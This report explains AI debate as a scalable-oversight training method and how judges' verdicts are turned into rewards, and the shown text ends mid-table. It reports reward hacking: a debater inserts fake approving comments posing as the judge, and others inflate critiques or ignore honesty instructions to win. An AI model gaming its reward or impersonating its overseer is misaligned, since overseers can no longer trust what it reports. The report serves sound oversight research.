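# Turning disagreeing judges' verdicts into a reward for AI debaters

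## How judges' verdicts train AI debaters

AI debate is a method for training AI models on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two models argue against each other, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training then makes the models more likely to argue as the winner did. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way for people to supervise AI systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are. Researchers now call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight.

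Most debate experiments since then have used questions with a right answer. Contested moral questions fit the method less easily, because careful people disagree about euthanasia or eating meat and there is no answer key to settle who is right. Training still needs one number for each debater at the end of each debate, so someone has to choose a rule for turning the judges' verdicts into that number. Depending on the rule, the models may learn to persuade people of many outlooks or to please the judges who hold the most common one.

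In this report, a debater is an AI model being trained to argue one side of a question before judges. A judge is a person or model that reads a debate and decides which side argued better or which is right. A verdict is one judge's decision on one debate. The reward is the number a debater is trained to increase.

### The debate game

In the original game, two debaters, Alice and Bob, see the same question and each state an answer. Nobody assigns them sides, and they may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides who won. The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, for instance to pick whoever said the most useful true thing.

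Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Because Alice raises the passport problem, the judge only has to weigh it.

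The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's equal loss, so each has a reason to look for flaws in what the other says. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but warned that without an independent definition of honesty, the two could collude on statements that sound consistent yet are both false.

This approach depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Where that holds, an opponent can expose a debater's lies, so the best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly. The paper treats the claim as something to test in each setting, but it also gives a mathematical reason for optimism. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, and also how many lie below half of it. If her total is false, then her count for the lower half or her count for the upper half must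 be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again and Bob picks again, until the range holds a single number. The judge can test whether that number is prime, and so catch Alice's lie, despite being unable to count all the primes.

This works because the argument ends in something any competent judge can check. A moral argument can end the same way, on a disputed fact, but it can also end on a premise such as "a person's life is theirs to dispose of", which some judges accept and others reject. Irving and colleagues remarked that someone could easily believe in debate for telling a photograph of a cat from one of a dog and still doubt it for complex moral questions. They also asked whether arguments would move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), listed debates on value-laden questions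 before biased judges among the tests still to run. Both passages rest on the assumption that some sentiments are wrong and some judges are biased, but on a contested question people also disagree about which ones.

### From a verdict to a change in the model

During training, one model usually argues both sides of the debate. This is called self-play, and it keeps the opponents evenly matched. In each training step, the model writes a debate and the judge gives a verdict. Software converts the verdict into a reward for each side, in the simplest case 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, to make statements with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely.

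Typically, the training software stops a debate at one turn, has the model write several alternative speeches for that turn, plays each version out to a verdict and compares the rewards. Training then shifts the model towards the speeches that earned higher rewards than the others.

The model learns from a judge's verdict only through the reward. A judge may vote for a speech because of its evidence, its tone or a moral outlook the judge shares, but the model's weights move in the same direction in every case. If two alternative speeches earn the same reward, training doesn't favor either, however differently the judges felt about them.

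*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports an early success. Copies of a small open model debated reading-comprehension questions about short stories, and the judge could see only the passages they quoted. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the team had tuned on human judgments of earlier debates. It gave a winner and a level of confidence, and the reward for each speech was the judge's expected final confidence in the speaker's side. After the debaters were trained, the judge picked the correct answer 4 percentage points more often. The team also trained a "consultant", a model that argues for one answer with no opponent, and found no such gain.

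In that study, the team tried three ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward: the confidence itself, its logarithm and its log-odds. Debaters trained on the confidence itself won a little under 60% of their debates against each of the other two kinds. So even with a single judge, the formula used to turn a verdict into a reward made some difference to how well the trained debaters did.

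### Debate training at Google DeepMind

The most thorough test so far is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the reward. Reward hacking occurs when the model in training learns to exploit errors in its reward and gets worse at the actual task.

The Google DeepMind team used competition-style mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution, Bob writes a critique of it, and the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both Alice and Bob. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stays fixed throughout. The judge gives eight verdicts on each debate. Alice's reward, r, is the fraction that favour her, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.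 The rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum, but the best strategies are the same as in a zero-sum game.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. In the baseline, there was no Bob, and the judge read only Alice's solution. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge, which gave a rough upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
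|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% |
| Judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. This figure is rough, because the gain in peak accuracy is only 2 points and the ceiling comes from a single training run. More importantly, accuracy levelled off near its peak when Bob was present, whereas in the baseline it fell while the reward kept climbing. In the baseline, Alice learned to insert comments approving the solution, written as if by the judge or the absent Bob. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

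The success depended partly on a word limit for critiques. In early runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favored longer ones. The team capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words, and thinks that without some such restriction, debaters will by default learn to fool the judge.

Training also led the debaters to do what earned reward, even when their instructions said otherwise. One version of Bob's instructions told it to act as an honest broker and confirm Alice's solution when it was right, but Bob was rewarded only when the judge ruled against Alice. By the end of training Bob rarely conceded, and it attacked and nitpicked just as it did when instructed to find fault. When the team told Alice to give wrong answers on purpose, training brought its accuracy back up to a similar peak, because correct answers were the easier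 way to win. An instruction to persuade people of every outlook probably would not survive training either if the reward favored something else.

All of these findings depend on the answer key. The team kept it out of the debaters' training but used it to draw the accuracy curves and to check how often the judge was right. Without it, the baseline run would have looked successful, since the reward kept rising. Nobody can draw an accuracy curve for a contested moral question. Kenton and colleagues say that tasks involving value judgments may behave differently, since persuasive or flattering arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones when there is no objective answer to anchor the judge.

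In a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with a small judge and measuring the results with a stronger one when a task has no automatic checks. That could work where the stronger judge makes fewer mistakes of the same kind, but it doesn't help much when two judges understand a debate equally well and want different things. They also say that in future training people will mostly not evaluate outputs themselves, and that human values will come in through audits and the design of the debate's rules. The rule that turns verdicts into rewards would be one way for those values to come in.

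### Why more than one judge

Suppose two judges read a debate about whether the law should let doctors help a dying patient end their life. One gives great weight to personal choice, while the other holds that deliberately ending a life is wrong whatever the patient wants. Both read attentively and make no factual errors, but they vote for opposite sides. If a designer trains debaters with the first judge alone, the models will become good at arguing from autonomy. The reward looks like a measure of argument quality, but it also reflects the judge's values, even though nobody decided that autonomy should count for more.

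DeepMind's eight verdicts come from one model answering the same question eight times. Averaging them smooths out chance variation in its answers but does not remove any bias the model has.

Researchers have mostly thought of extra judges as a way to reduce error. Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might do better than one judge, and that designers could give more weight to people who judge well, identified by a separate test or by comparison with a stronger signal such as the majority's vote. This is sensible for factual questions, but on a moral question, weighting judges by how often they agree with the majority would reduce the minority's influence on the verdict.

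Panels of judges have also had little testing. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that earlier debate experiments used one judge per debate. They assigned several judges, human or AI, to each debate about little-known scientific and technological developments. Increasing the number of AI judges from three to seven did not improve accuracy, and they concluded that the number of judges mattered less than who the judges were and how their votes were combined. They could tell which combinations worked because every question had a true answer.

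On a moral question, adding judges forces the designer to decide how to combine their verdicts when they disagree. A single judge's verdict can serve directly as the reward. If five judges split three to two, however, the winning side might receive 1 because it has a majority, 0.6 because it has three of the five votes, or some other number that depends on who the two dissenters are. The designer has to choose one of these rewards explicitly, and each reflects a different view of whose values count.

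Here, a panel is the set of judges who rule on one debate, and an aggregation rule is the function that turns their verdicts into a reward. A group is a set of judges who tend to vote alike. A designer might identify groups from a trait that judges declare, such as religion or party, or from the voting record. A debater's vote share is the fraction of judges, in the whole panel or in one group, who side with it.

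This example uses invented numbers to compare the rules. A panel of 100 judges, 60 from group A and 40 from group B, hears a debate on a contested moral question. At one turn, the model produces two alternative speeches for the same side, and each faces the same opponent. The one-group speech appeals strongly to group A but puts off nearly everyone in group B. The cross-group speech wins a more modest majority in each group.

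| | Vote share in group A (60 judges) | Vote share in group B (40 judges) | Overall vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-group speech | 90% (54 votes) | 10% (4 votes) | 58% |
| Cross-group speech | 60% (36 votes) | 55% (22 votes) | 58% |

Both speeches win 58 of 100 votes. The one-group speech loses 36 of the 40 judges in group B. The cross-group speech loses only 18 of them, but it wins 18 fewer votes in group A.

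## Choosing the judges and recording their disagreement

The one-group speech and the cross-group speech each win 58 of 100 votes, so a reward can treat them differently only if the designer has collected more than the votes. The designer also chooses the judges, and that choice can favour one speech before anyone picks an aggregation rule.

### The limit of anonymous votes

Suppose each judge votes yes or no on whether the debater won, and the software doesn't record which judge cast which vote. The record then shows only how many judges voted yes. If the panel's size is known, the vote share gives the same information.

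Both speeches have a vote share of 0.58, so any rule that computes the reward from the vote share alone gives them the same reward. This is true whether the reward is 1 for any majority, the vote share itself, or its square.

Labeling each judge A or B is enough to distinguish the two speeches. The one-group speech gets a vote share of 0.90 in one group and 0.10 in the other, while the cross-group speech gets 0.60 and 0.55. A reward rule can use this difference but doesn't have to.

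The tie at 58 votes also depends on the mix of judges. If a fraction *w* of the panel comes from group A, the one-group speech wins a share of 0.10 + 0.80*w* and the cross-group speech wins 0.55 + 0.05*w*. The two are equal only when *w* is 0.6. With 50 judges from each group, the cross-group speech leads 57.5% to 50%. With 70 judges from group A, the one-group speech leads 66% to 58.5%. So whoever recruits the judges can decide which speech training favours without changing the rule. A designer could test which panel is more accurate on a factual question, but for a moral question the designer has to say whom the panel is meant to represent.

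### What to put on the ballot

| Item | Cost | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| A code identifying the judge | Secure storage, some loss of privacy | Linking one judge's answers across questions and debates |
| Group or voting history | A short survey, or many votes from each judge | A separate vote share for each group |
| Opinion before the debate | One more question per debate | Measuring who changed their mind |
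| Verdict after the debate | The time to read the whole debate | Any reward at all |
| Confidence in the verdict | A few seconds | Telling a slight preference from a firm one |
| Rating of argument quality | One more question, with answers that depend partly on belief | Credit from judges who still disagree |

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, collected most of these in an experiment on factual claims about COVID-19. Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. Two copies of the model GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either one. Afterwards the judge gave a final verdict, a new confidence score and a written reason.

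The team screened 650 people to find 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. They kept 448 debate sessions of about 11 minutes each, roughly 82 hours of judging. At that pace, a panel of 100 people would need more than 180,000 hours in total to judge 10,000 debates. People can therefore judge a sample, but models will have to give most of the verdicts in training.

The confidence scores also need care, because judges in this experiment were overconfident, most of all when they reported more than 80. The team could see this because the claims had known answers. On a moral question, nobody can check whether one judge's 90 means the same as another's 70, which is a problem for any rule that weights votes by confidence.

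### How much prior beliefs matter

*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments by the psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann. The results suggest that judges can't set their opinions aside and rate only how well each side argued. Participants gave their beliefs about eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States, and rated an argument about each. They rated good arguments above bad ones, but whether they agreed with an argument affected the rating about three times as much as whether the argument was good. In one test, the left-leaning and right-leaning arguments used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants still preferred the version that supported their own side.

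The effect of belief on ratings varies in size between studies. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, tested 152 people in the United States with 75-word arguments and a six-point quality scale. Participants who agreed most strongly with a claim rated arguments for it about 1.95 points higher than those who disagreed most strongly. Replacing an appeal to authority with a good argument raised ratings by 1.45 points. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, tested another 112 people and found a difference of 1.2 points for belief, compared with 0.68 between good and self-contradictory arguments. Both belief figures compare people with the most extreme views, so the effect would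 be smaller among people with milder ones.

Replacing verdicts with quality ratings therefore doesn't remove the influence of belief, but the ratings may still be useful. In these two studies, supporters gave higher ratings than opponents overall, but the gap between good and bad arguments was about the same for both groups. If that holds for debates, a panel's beliefs will shift its ratings of two speeches on the same side by similar amounts, and the difference between the ratings will mostly reflect the speeches. The effect of belief won't cancel out when the speeches argue opposite sides.

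Letting a prior belief affect a rating isn't always a mistake. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues point out that a reasonable person can use what they already know when judging an argument. On a moral question, the prior belief may also express the values that the designer wants the panel to represent.

Asking judges for their opinions in advance seems to do little harm. In one of the experiments Hedrih describes, half the participants stated their beliefs before rating the arguments and half afterwards, and the order made no apparent difference. But those participants rated single arguments, and a judge who has just written down an opinion could still be more reluctant to vote against it after a debate.

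Prior beliefs did not stop judges from learning when the question had a correct answer. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of mainstream judges from 64.2% to 71.1% and of sceptical judges from 62.0% to 69.0%. With a lone AI consultant, which argued for the correct answer half the time, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% among mainstream judges and rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptical ones. Final accuracy was therefore higher with debate than with the consultant, by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones, though the second difference could easily be due to chance. The team repeated the comparison on climate claims, but only with AI judges.

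This is encouraging for moral debates that depend on a disputed fact, but it is weaker evidence about debates over values. The two groups also started only about 2 points apart in accuracy, so their general views on COVID-19 may not have made them disagree much about specific claims, such as whether cloth masks block less virus than surgical ones.

### Rewarding changed opinions

If judges tend to vote for what they already believed, one remedy is to reward debaters for changing judges' opinions. Each side's reward would be the share of judges who supported it after the debate minus the share who supported it before.

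For a fixed question, side and panel, subtracting *p*, the share of judges who supported the side beforehand, doesn't change which speech does better. If one speech ends with a share of *x* and another with *y*, their rewards are *x* − *p* and *y* − *p*, which still differ by *x* − *y*. If half the panel supported the side beforehand, both example speeches earn 0.08 instead of 0.58. Training that compares alternative speeches for the same turn will push the model in the same direction as before.

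Subtracting judges' initial support from their final support matters when debaters choose their own side, as they do in the original debate game. Suppose 70% of judges initially favour yes, and a debater would end with 72% support by arguing yes or 45% by arguing no. If the reward is the final vote share, yes earns 0.72 and no earns 0.45, so debaters learn to pick the popular answer. If the reward is the change in support, yes earns 0.02 and no earns 0.15. This removes the gain from picking the popular side, but it can favour the unpopular side too much. A debater defending a view that 95% of judges already hold can earn at most 0.05, however good the speech. The subtraction also helps when different judges hear the two speeches, because it corrects for one panel being more favourable from the start.

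Another proposal counts only converts, the judges who opposed a side before the debate and support it afterwards. This can change the ranking because it ignores supporters whom the speech drives away. The table below scores the example speeches from two invented starting points, assuming judges within each group switch in only one direction.

| Supporters before the debate | Speech | Converts | Supporters lost | Net change |
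|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 60 in A, 20 of 40 in B | One-group | 24 | 16 | +8 |
| 30 of 60 in A, 20 of 40 in B | Cross-group | 8 | 0 | +8 |
| 54 of 60 in A, 4 of 40 in B | One-group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 54 of 60 in A, 4 of 40 in B | Cross-group | 18 | 18 | 0 |

When both groups start evenly split, counting converts gives the one-group speech three times the reward of the cross-group speech. When group A already supports the side and group B opposes it, only the cross-group speech gets any reward. Counting converts therefore rewards winning over whichever judges were opposed, who may all belong to the largest group, so it is not a cross-group rule.

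Counting converts also stops the game from being zero-sum. In the last row of the table, the debater gains 18 converts from group B and the opponent gains 18 from group A, so both would benefit from unsettling as many judges as possible. Counting converts also needs a more detailed ballot, because the software has to link each judge's answers from before and after the debate, while net change needs only the two totals.

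A change of mind also doesn't necessarily show that the argument was good. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges changed their answers more often after hearing the lone consultant than after a debate (38.3% against 24.1% of the time for mainstream judges, and 34.8% against 28.2% for sceptical ones). Yet among mainstream judges, the consultant lowered accuracy and debate raised it. Judges who started out wrong were also more likely to switch to the right answer after a debate if their initial confidence was low (61.5%) than if it was high (33.3%). Rewarding debaters for the number of judges who change their minds may therefore train them to target those who were least sure at the start.

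### People and models as judges

A model can judge thousands of debates cheaply, but its verdicts may not resemble those of the people it replaces. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models on questions without a consensus. They first asked each model to answer the question or say it was debatable. Then two copies of the model debated the question for three rounds, and a third copy could pick a winner or declare a tie.

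| Model | Moral dilemmas: neutral when answering | Moral dilemmas: ties after debate | Controversial questions: neutral when answering | Controversial questions: ties after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 30% | 94% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 1% | 90% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 5% | 94% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 53% | 96% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 19% | 99% | 38% |

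The moral dilemmas in the table are 43 stories on which at most 70% of human respondents gave the same answer. A model that declined to take a side in conversation usually took one as a judge. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which became more neutral after debate on a second set of moral questions, taken from an online advice forum.

A judge can take sides, as people do, but it's a problem when copies of one model all take the same side on a question that splits people. Radharapu and colleagues found that the models with the most consistent verdicts on written answers also matched the spread of human opinion least. In moral dilemmas, the models often reasoned in a utilitarian way, for example by favouring whichever option saved more lives. A panel of such judges would give that outlook a larger share of the vote than it has among people.

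The models' verdicts may also have depended little on the debate. Each judge declared ties at about the same rate whichever model was debating, and the team concluded that judges keep to their own stance. The evidence is indirect, since a stable rate of ties doesn't prove that the same side kept winning. If the conclusion is right, these verdicts would make a poor reward, because a debater can't learn much from a verdict that no speech would have changed. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the test is worth repeating on current ones.

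The wording of the ballot also affects how often a judge stays neutral. GPT-4o stayed neutral on 84% of the moral dilemmas when the team offered a neutral option and on 30% when they didn't. A designer who wants to know which judges are undecided should include a neutral option.

Using several different models as judges produces more disagreement, but the judges can still share a lean toward one side. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), Prasad and Nguyen held 60 debates on policy questions before a jury of six judges, two copies each of three models. The jury was unanimous in 23 debates (38.3%). One judge dissented in 11 debates and two in 19, and the jury split three to three in the remaining 7. The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the debates, although the team had tried to write balanced motions.

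Some of that disagreement was noise, since the same judge could give different verdicts on the same debate. A designer can measure the noise by having each model judge every debate several times. If a model disagrees with itself as often as it disagrees with the others, the disagreement between models is little evidence that they have different outlooks.

Another option is to tell a model to judge as a particular kind of person would. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of individual human judges and had them judge the same debates. The AI judges agreed with the matching person 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for AI judges given no description and 50% for guessing. The AI judges with descriptions were more accurate than the people, at up to 78.5% against 70.1%. That accuracy is valuable on a factual question, but on a moral question the designer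 needs the AI judges to vote as those people would, and the descriptions didn't improve that match.

In the same experiment, hiding the judges' descriptions from the debaters lowered the AI judges' accuracy only slightly, from 78.5% to 77.3%. A designer who worries that debaters will tailor their speeches to each judge could accept that loss and have the software use group labels only to compute rewards.

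### Declared groups and groups found from votes

The simplest way to group judges is to ask them about their backgrounds and beliefs. For instance, Durmus and Cardie (2019) looked at readers' political and religious ideology alongside the debaters' language in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*. Declared groups are available from the first debate, and outsiders can understand and challenge them. But the designer has to guess which traits matter. For example, religion may divide judges on euthanasia but hardly at all on eating meat.

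The alternative is to group judges by how they vote. The software counts how often each pair of judges agrees across many debates and puts judges who usually agree into the same group. The Community Notes algorithm, which the social network X uses to choose fact-checking notes, similarly infers viewpoints from ratings. Grouping judges by their votes can reveal divisions that nobody thought to ask about, and judges don't have to disclose anything about themselves except their votes.

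The votes used to group judges have to come from other debates. If the software grouped judges by their votes on the debate it was scoring, it would find one group that unanimously backed the debater and another that rejected the debater, no matter what the debater said.

Finding groups this way also takes many votes. The human judges in the COVID-19 experiment completed an average of 8.8 debates each. Two judges who vote at random on nine shared debates will agree on at least seven about 9% of the time. With 68 judges there are 2,278 pairs, so about 200 pairs would agree that often by chance. Methods that analyse all the votes together can do better than comparing pairs, but they still need judges whose debates overlap. Model judges can easily supply the votes, but the groups may then reflect which company built each model more than any division among people.

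Groups found from votes may also shift during training, as the debaters learn new arguments and judges respond to them. To avoid this, researchers can have every judge answer a fixed set of moral questions before training starts and form the groups from those answers. This takes minutes per judge instead of hours, and the groups stay the same across debates.

Whichever method a designer uses, it is worth checking on new debates that the groups vote differently. If they don't, each speech will get nearly the same vote share in every group, and a cross-group rule will give almost the same reward as a plain average.

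## Using a majority vote or an average of votes

The two simplest aggregation rules need no group labels. Under a majority reward, a debater gets 1 if more than half the panel sides with it and 0 otherwise. Under a vote-share reward, it gets the fraction of the panel that sides with it, as Alice did in the Google DeepMind experiment. With an odd number of judges, both rules keep the game constant-sum.

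Both example speeches win 58 of 100 votes, so they tie under either rule. But training will mostly use much smaller panels, where a speech that averages 58% of the votes will sometimes lose. How often it loses depends on where its votes come from.

### The example on a panel of five

Suppose the panel has three judges from group A and two from group B, the same 60–40 mix as before, and each judge votes independently. An A judge votes for the one-group speech with probability 0.9 and a B judge with probability 0.1. For the cross-group speech, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.55. A debater needs three votes and can get them in three ways.

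| Votes from A | Votes needed from B | One-group speech | Cross-group speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | None | 0.729 | 0.216 |
| 2 of 3 | At least 1 | 0.243 × 0.19 = 0.046 | 0.432 × 0.7975 = 0.345 |
| 1 of 3 | Both | 0.027 × 0.01 = 0.0003 | 0.288 × 0.3025 = 0.087 |
| **Probability of a majority** | | **0.775** | **0.648** |

Both speeches still have an average vote share of 0.58, so a vote-share reward is the same for both. A majority reward, however, trains the model towards the one-group speech.

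The majority reward does this because votes beyond the third don't increase it. The one-group speech usually wins all three A judges and loses both B judges, which is just enough for a majority. The cross-group speech wins four or five votes on 30% of panels, compared with 14% for the one-group speech, but those extra votes don't make up for the panels where it wins fewer than three.

A majority reward favours a speech whose support is concentrated in the larger group of judges and penalises one whose support is concentrated in the smaller group. For example, a speech that wins 90% of group B, the smaller group, and 10% of group A has an average vote share of 0.42 and wins a majority with probability 0.22. A speech that wins 42% of each group has the same average share but wins a majority with probability 0.35.

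Training changes a model in small steps, so how much each rule rewards a slightly better speech also matters. Under a majority reward, one judge's vote makes a difference only when the other four split two to two. For the one-group speech, the probability of this is 0.69 for an A judge and 0.22 for a B judge. Making one A judge slightly more likely to agree therefore raises the expected reward about three times as much as doing the same for a B judge. For the cross-group speech, the probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.36 and 0.35. A majority reward thus does little to push a model with balanced support towards group A, but once the model leans towards group A, the reward pushes it further in that direction.

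Under the vote share, each vote a debater wins from a panel of five adds 0.2 to the reward, however the other judges vote. The vote share is still not a cross-group rule, because a debater can raise it by gaining votes in the larger group while losing more in the smaller one. Group A has 60% of the judges, so a gain of 10 percentage points there raises the overall share by 6 points, while the same gain in group B raises it by 4. A change to a speech that gains 10 points in group A and loses 14 in group B therefore raises the overall share by 0.4 points. A designer could avoid this by giving each group equal weight, but that requires group labels.

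### Fixed panels and random panels

The one-group speech has its advantage only because every panel contains three A judges. Suppose the software instead draws five judges at random from a large pool that is 60% group A. Each judge drawn has a 0.58 chance of backing either speech, so each speech wins a majority with probability 0.647. About a third of these panels have more B judges than A judges, and the one-group speech usually loses on those panels.

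A designer who wants a majority reward can therefore remove this advantage by drawing a new panel at random for each debate. A fixed panel of models doesn't remove it. If three of five models on the panel share an outlook, they form a safe bloc throughout training.

Enlarging a fixed panel also narrows the gap between the two speeches' win rates. With 60 A judges and 40 B judges voting independently, the one-group speech wins a majority about 99% of the time and the cross-group speech about 94%. But the majority reward then gives the debater almost no reason to persuade the judges who still disagree, because a speech that wins 58 votes gets the same reward as one that wins 95.

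Discarding the margin also discards information about the dissenters. The same happens if a designer trains a reward model on only the majority label from each debate. A reward model is trained on past judgments to score new outputs in the judges' place.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known mathematical argument for majority voting in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out a modern version, in which a group chooses between two answers, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the probability of a correct majority rises with the size of the group, counting odd sizes only, and approaches 1.

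If each judge is right 60% of the time, for example, a majority vote of five judges is right 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. If each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

A contested moral question puts all three assumptions in doubt. The first is that a correct answer exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that jury theorems could cover values or preferences if these can be correct or incorrect, but notes that this is more controversial for them than for beliefs. Some philosophers think moral questions have correct answers, and a designer may agree, but the designer still has no list of those answers to check verdicts against.

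The assumption about competence fails even if there is a correct answer. Suppose group A is larger than group B, and 90% of group A and 10% of group B vote yes. Whichever answer is right, one of the groups picks it only 10% of the time. A larger panel is more likely to return a yes verdict, but it is more accurate only if group A is right.

Independence is doubtful for factual questions too. Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they share evidence, training or a way of looking at the problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated". Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors in a courtroom all depend on one body of evidence. Judges in AI debate likewise all read the same transcript.

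For example, suppose that in 90% of debates the transcript is clear and each judge is right 70% of the time, while in the other 10% it is misleading and each judge is right 30% of the time. As the panel grows, the majority becomes almost always right about the clear debates and almost always wrong about the misleading ones, so its accuracy levels off at 90%. The theorem would predict near-certainty, because judges are right 66% of the time overall. Training can lower the majority's accuracy further, because a debater that wins with misleading speeches will produce more of them.

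Treating each kind of transcript separately may well make judges' errors independent, but judges are probably wrong more often than right about the misleading transcripts, which would violate the theorem's assumption about competence. The encyclopedia calls this the fundamental tension between the two assumptions. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore proved a more modest theorem, in which large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible.

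Another defence of majority voting is that it gives every judge an equal say. This argument doesn't require a correct answer, so it suits moral questions better. However, rewarding debaters by vote share also gives every judge an equal say, without adding a bonus for winning a safe bloc of judges.

### How many votes a panel of models contains

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far model judges fall short of independence. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of short texts relate, for instance whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The models judged three sets of 1,000 pairs. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the majority label was taken as the correct answer.

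The calculation uses the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. For *k* judges with an average correlation of *c*, the effective number of independent votes is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*). On the first set of items, *c* was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. On the other two sets, they were equivalent to about 2.4 and 2.5. At a correlation of 0.391, adding more similar judges could not raise the effective number above about 2.6.

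On the first set, nine independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The panel reached 72.0%, barely above its best single member's 71.8%. On the other two sets, the best single judge beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. Even when all nine judges agreed on the first set, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and using a standard statistical method to estimate each judge's error rates. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

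This experiment counted any departure from the human majority as an error, so the models often disagreed with that majority together. For a moral question, that suggests a panel of nine models may represent only a couple of outlooks, and averaging their votes won't add more outlooks. The tasks were about language rather than ethics, and some of the models are now old, so a designer should repeat the measurement with the judges and questions used in training.

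### Voting and discussion compared

The most direct evidence on panels in debate is a 2026 study of 507 human judgments by Carro and colleagues. Each person chose between two statements, usually read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

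| How people decided | Correct before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Three votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI judges | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The gains from debate in the first three rows are statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each, after correcting for the number of tests), meaning that a difference this large would arise less than 3% of the time if debate had no effect. The gains in the last two rows are not significant (p = 0.118 and p = 1.0). Judges who instead questioned a lone consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

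Carro and colleagues formed the 72 three-person panels after the judges had voted, by grouping people who had read the same debate. The members never met, so their votes were separate. Across the three experiments that supplied the judges, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. Under the Condorcet formula, a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, close to the 62.5% observed. The theorem therefore gives a reasonable estimate for people answering factual questions, at least for very small panels.

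When groups of two to four people held discussions of 3 to 10 minutes, their accuracy hardly changed, although their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 out of 100.

The team also tested panels of models. The uniform panels used copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while the mixed panels drew on five models and gave each judge a demographic description. In every panel, the instructions gave some judges a correct belief about the general topic and others a mistaken one. The correct group outnumbered the mistaken group by one judge in some panels, and the reverse was true in others. The table shows accuracy before the debate and at the end of the procedure.

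| Procedure | Panel | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Uniform | 50.5% → 53.8% | 52.5% → 56.3% |
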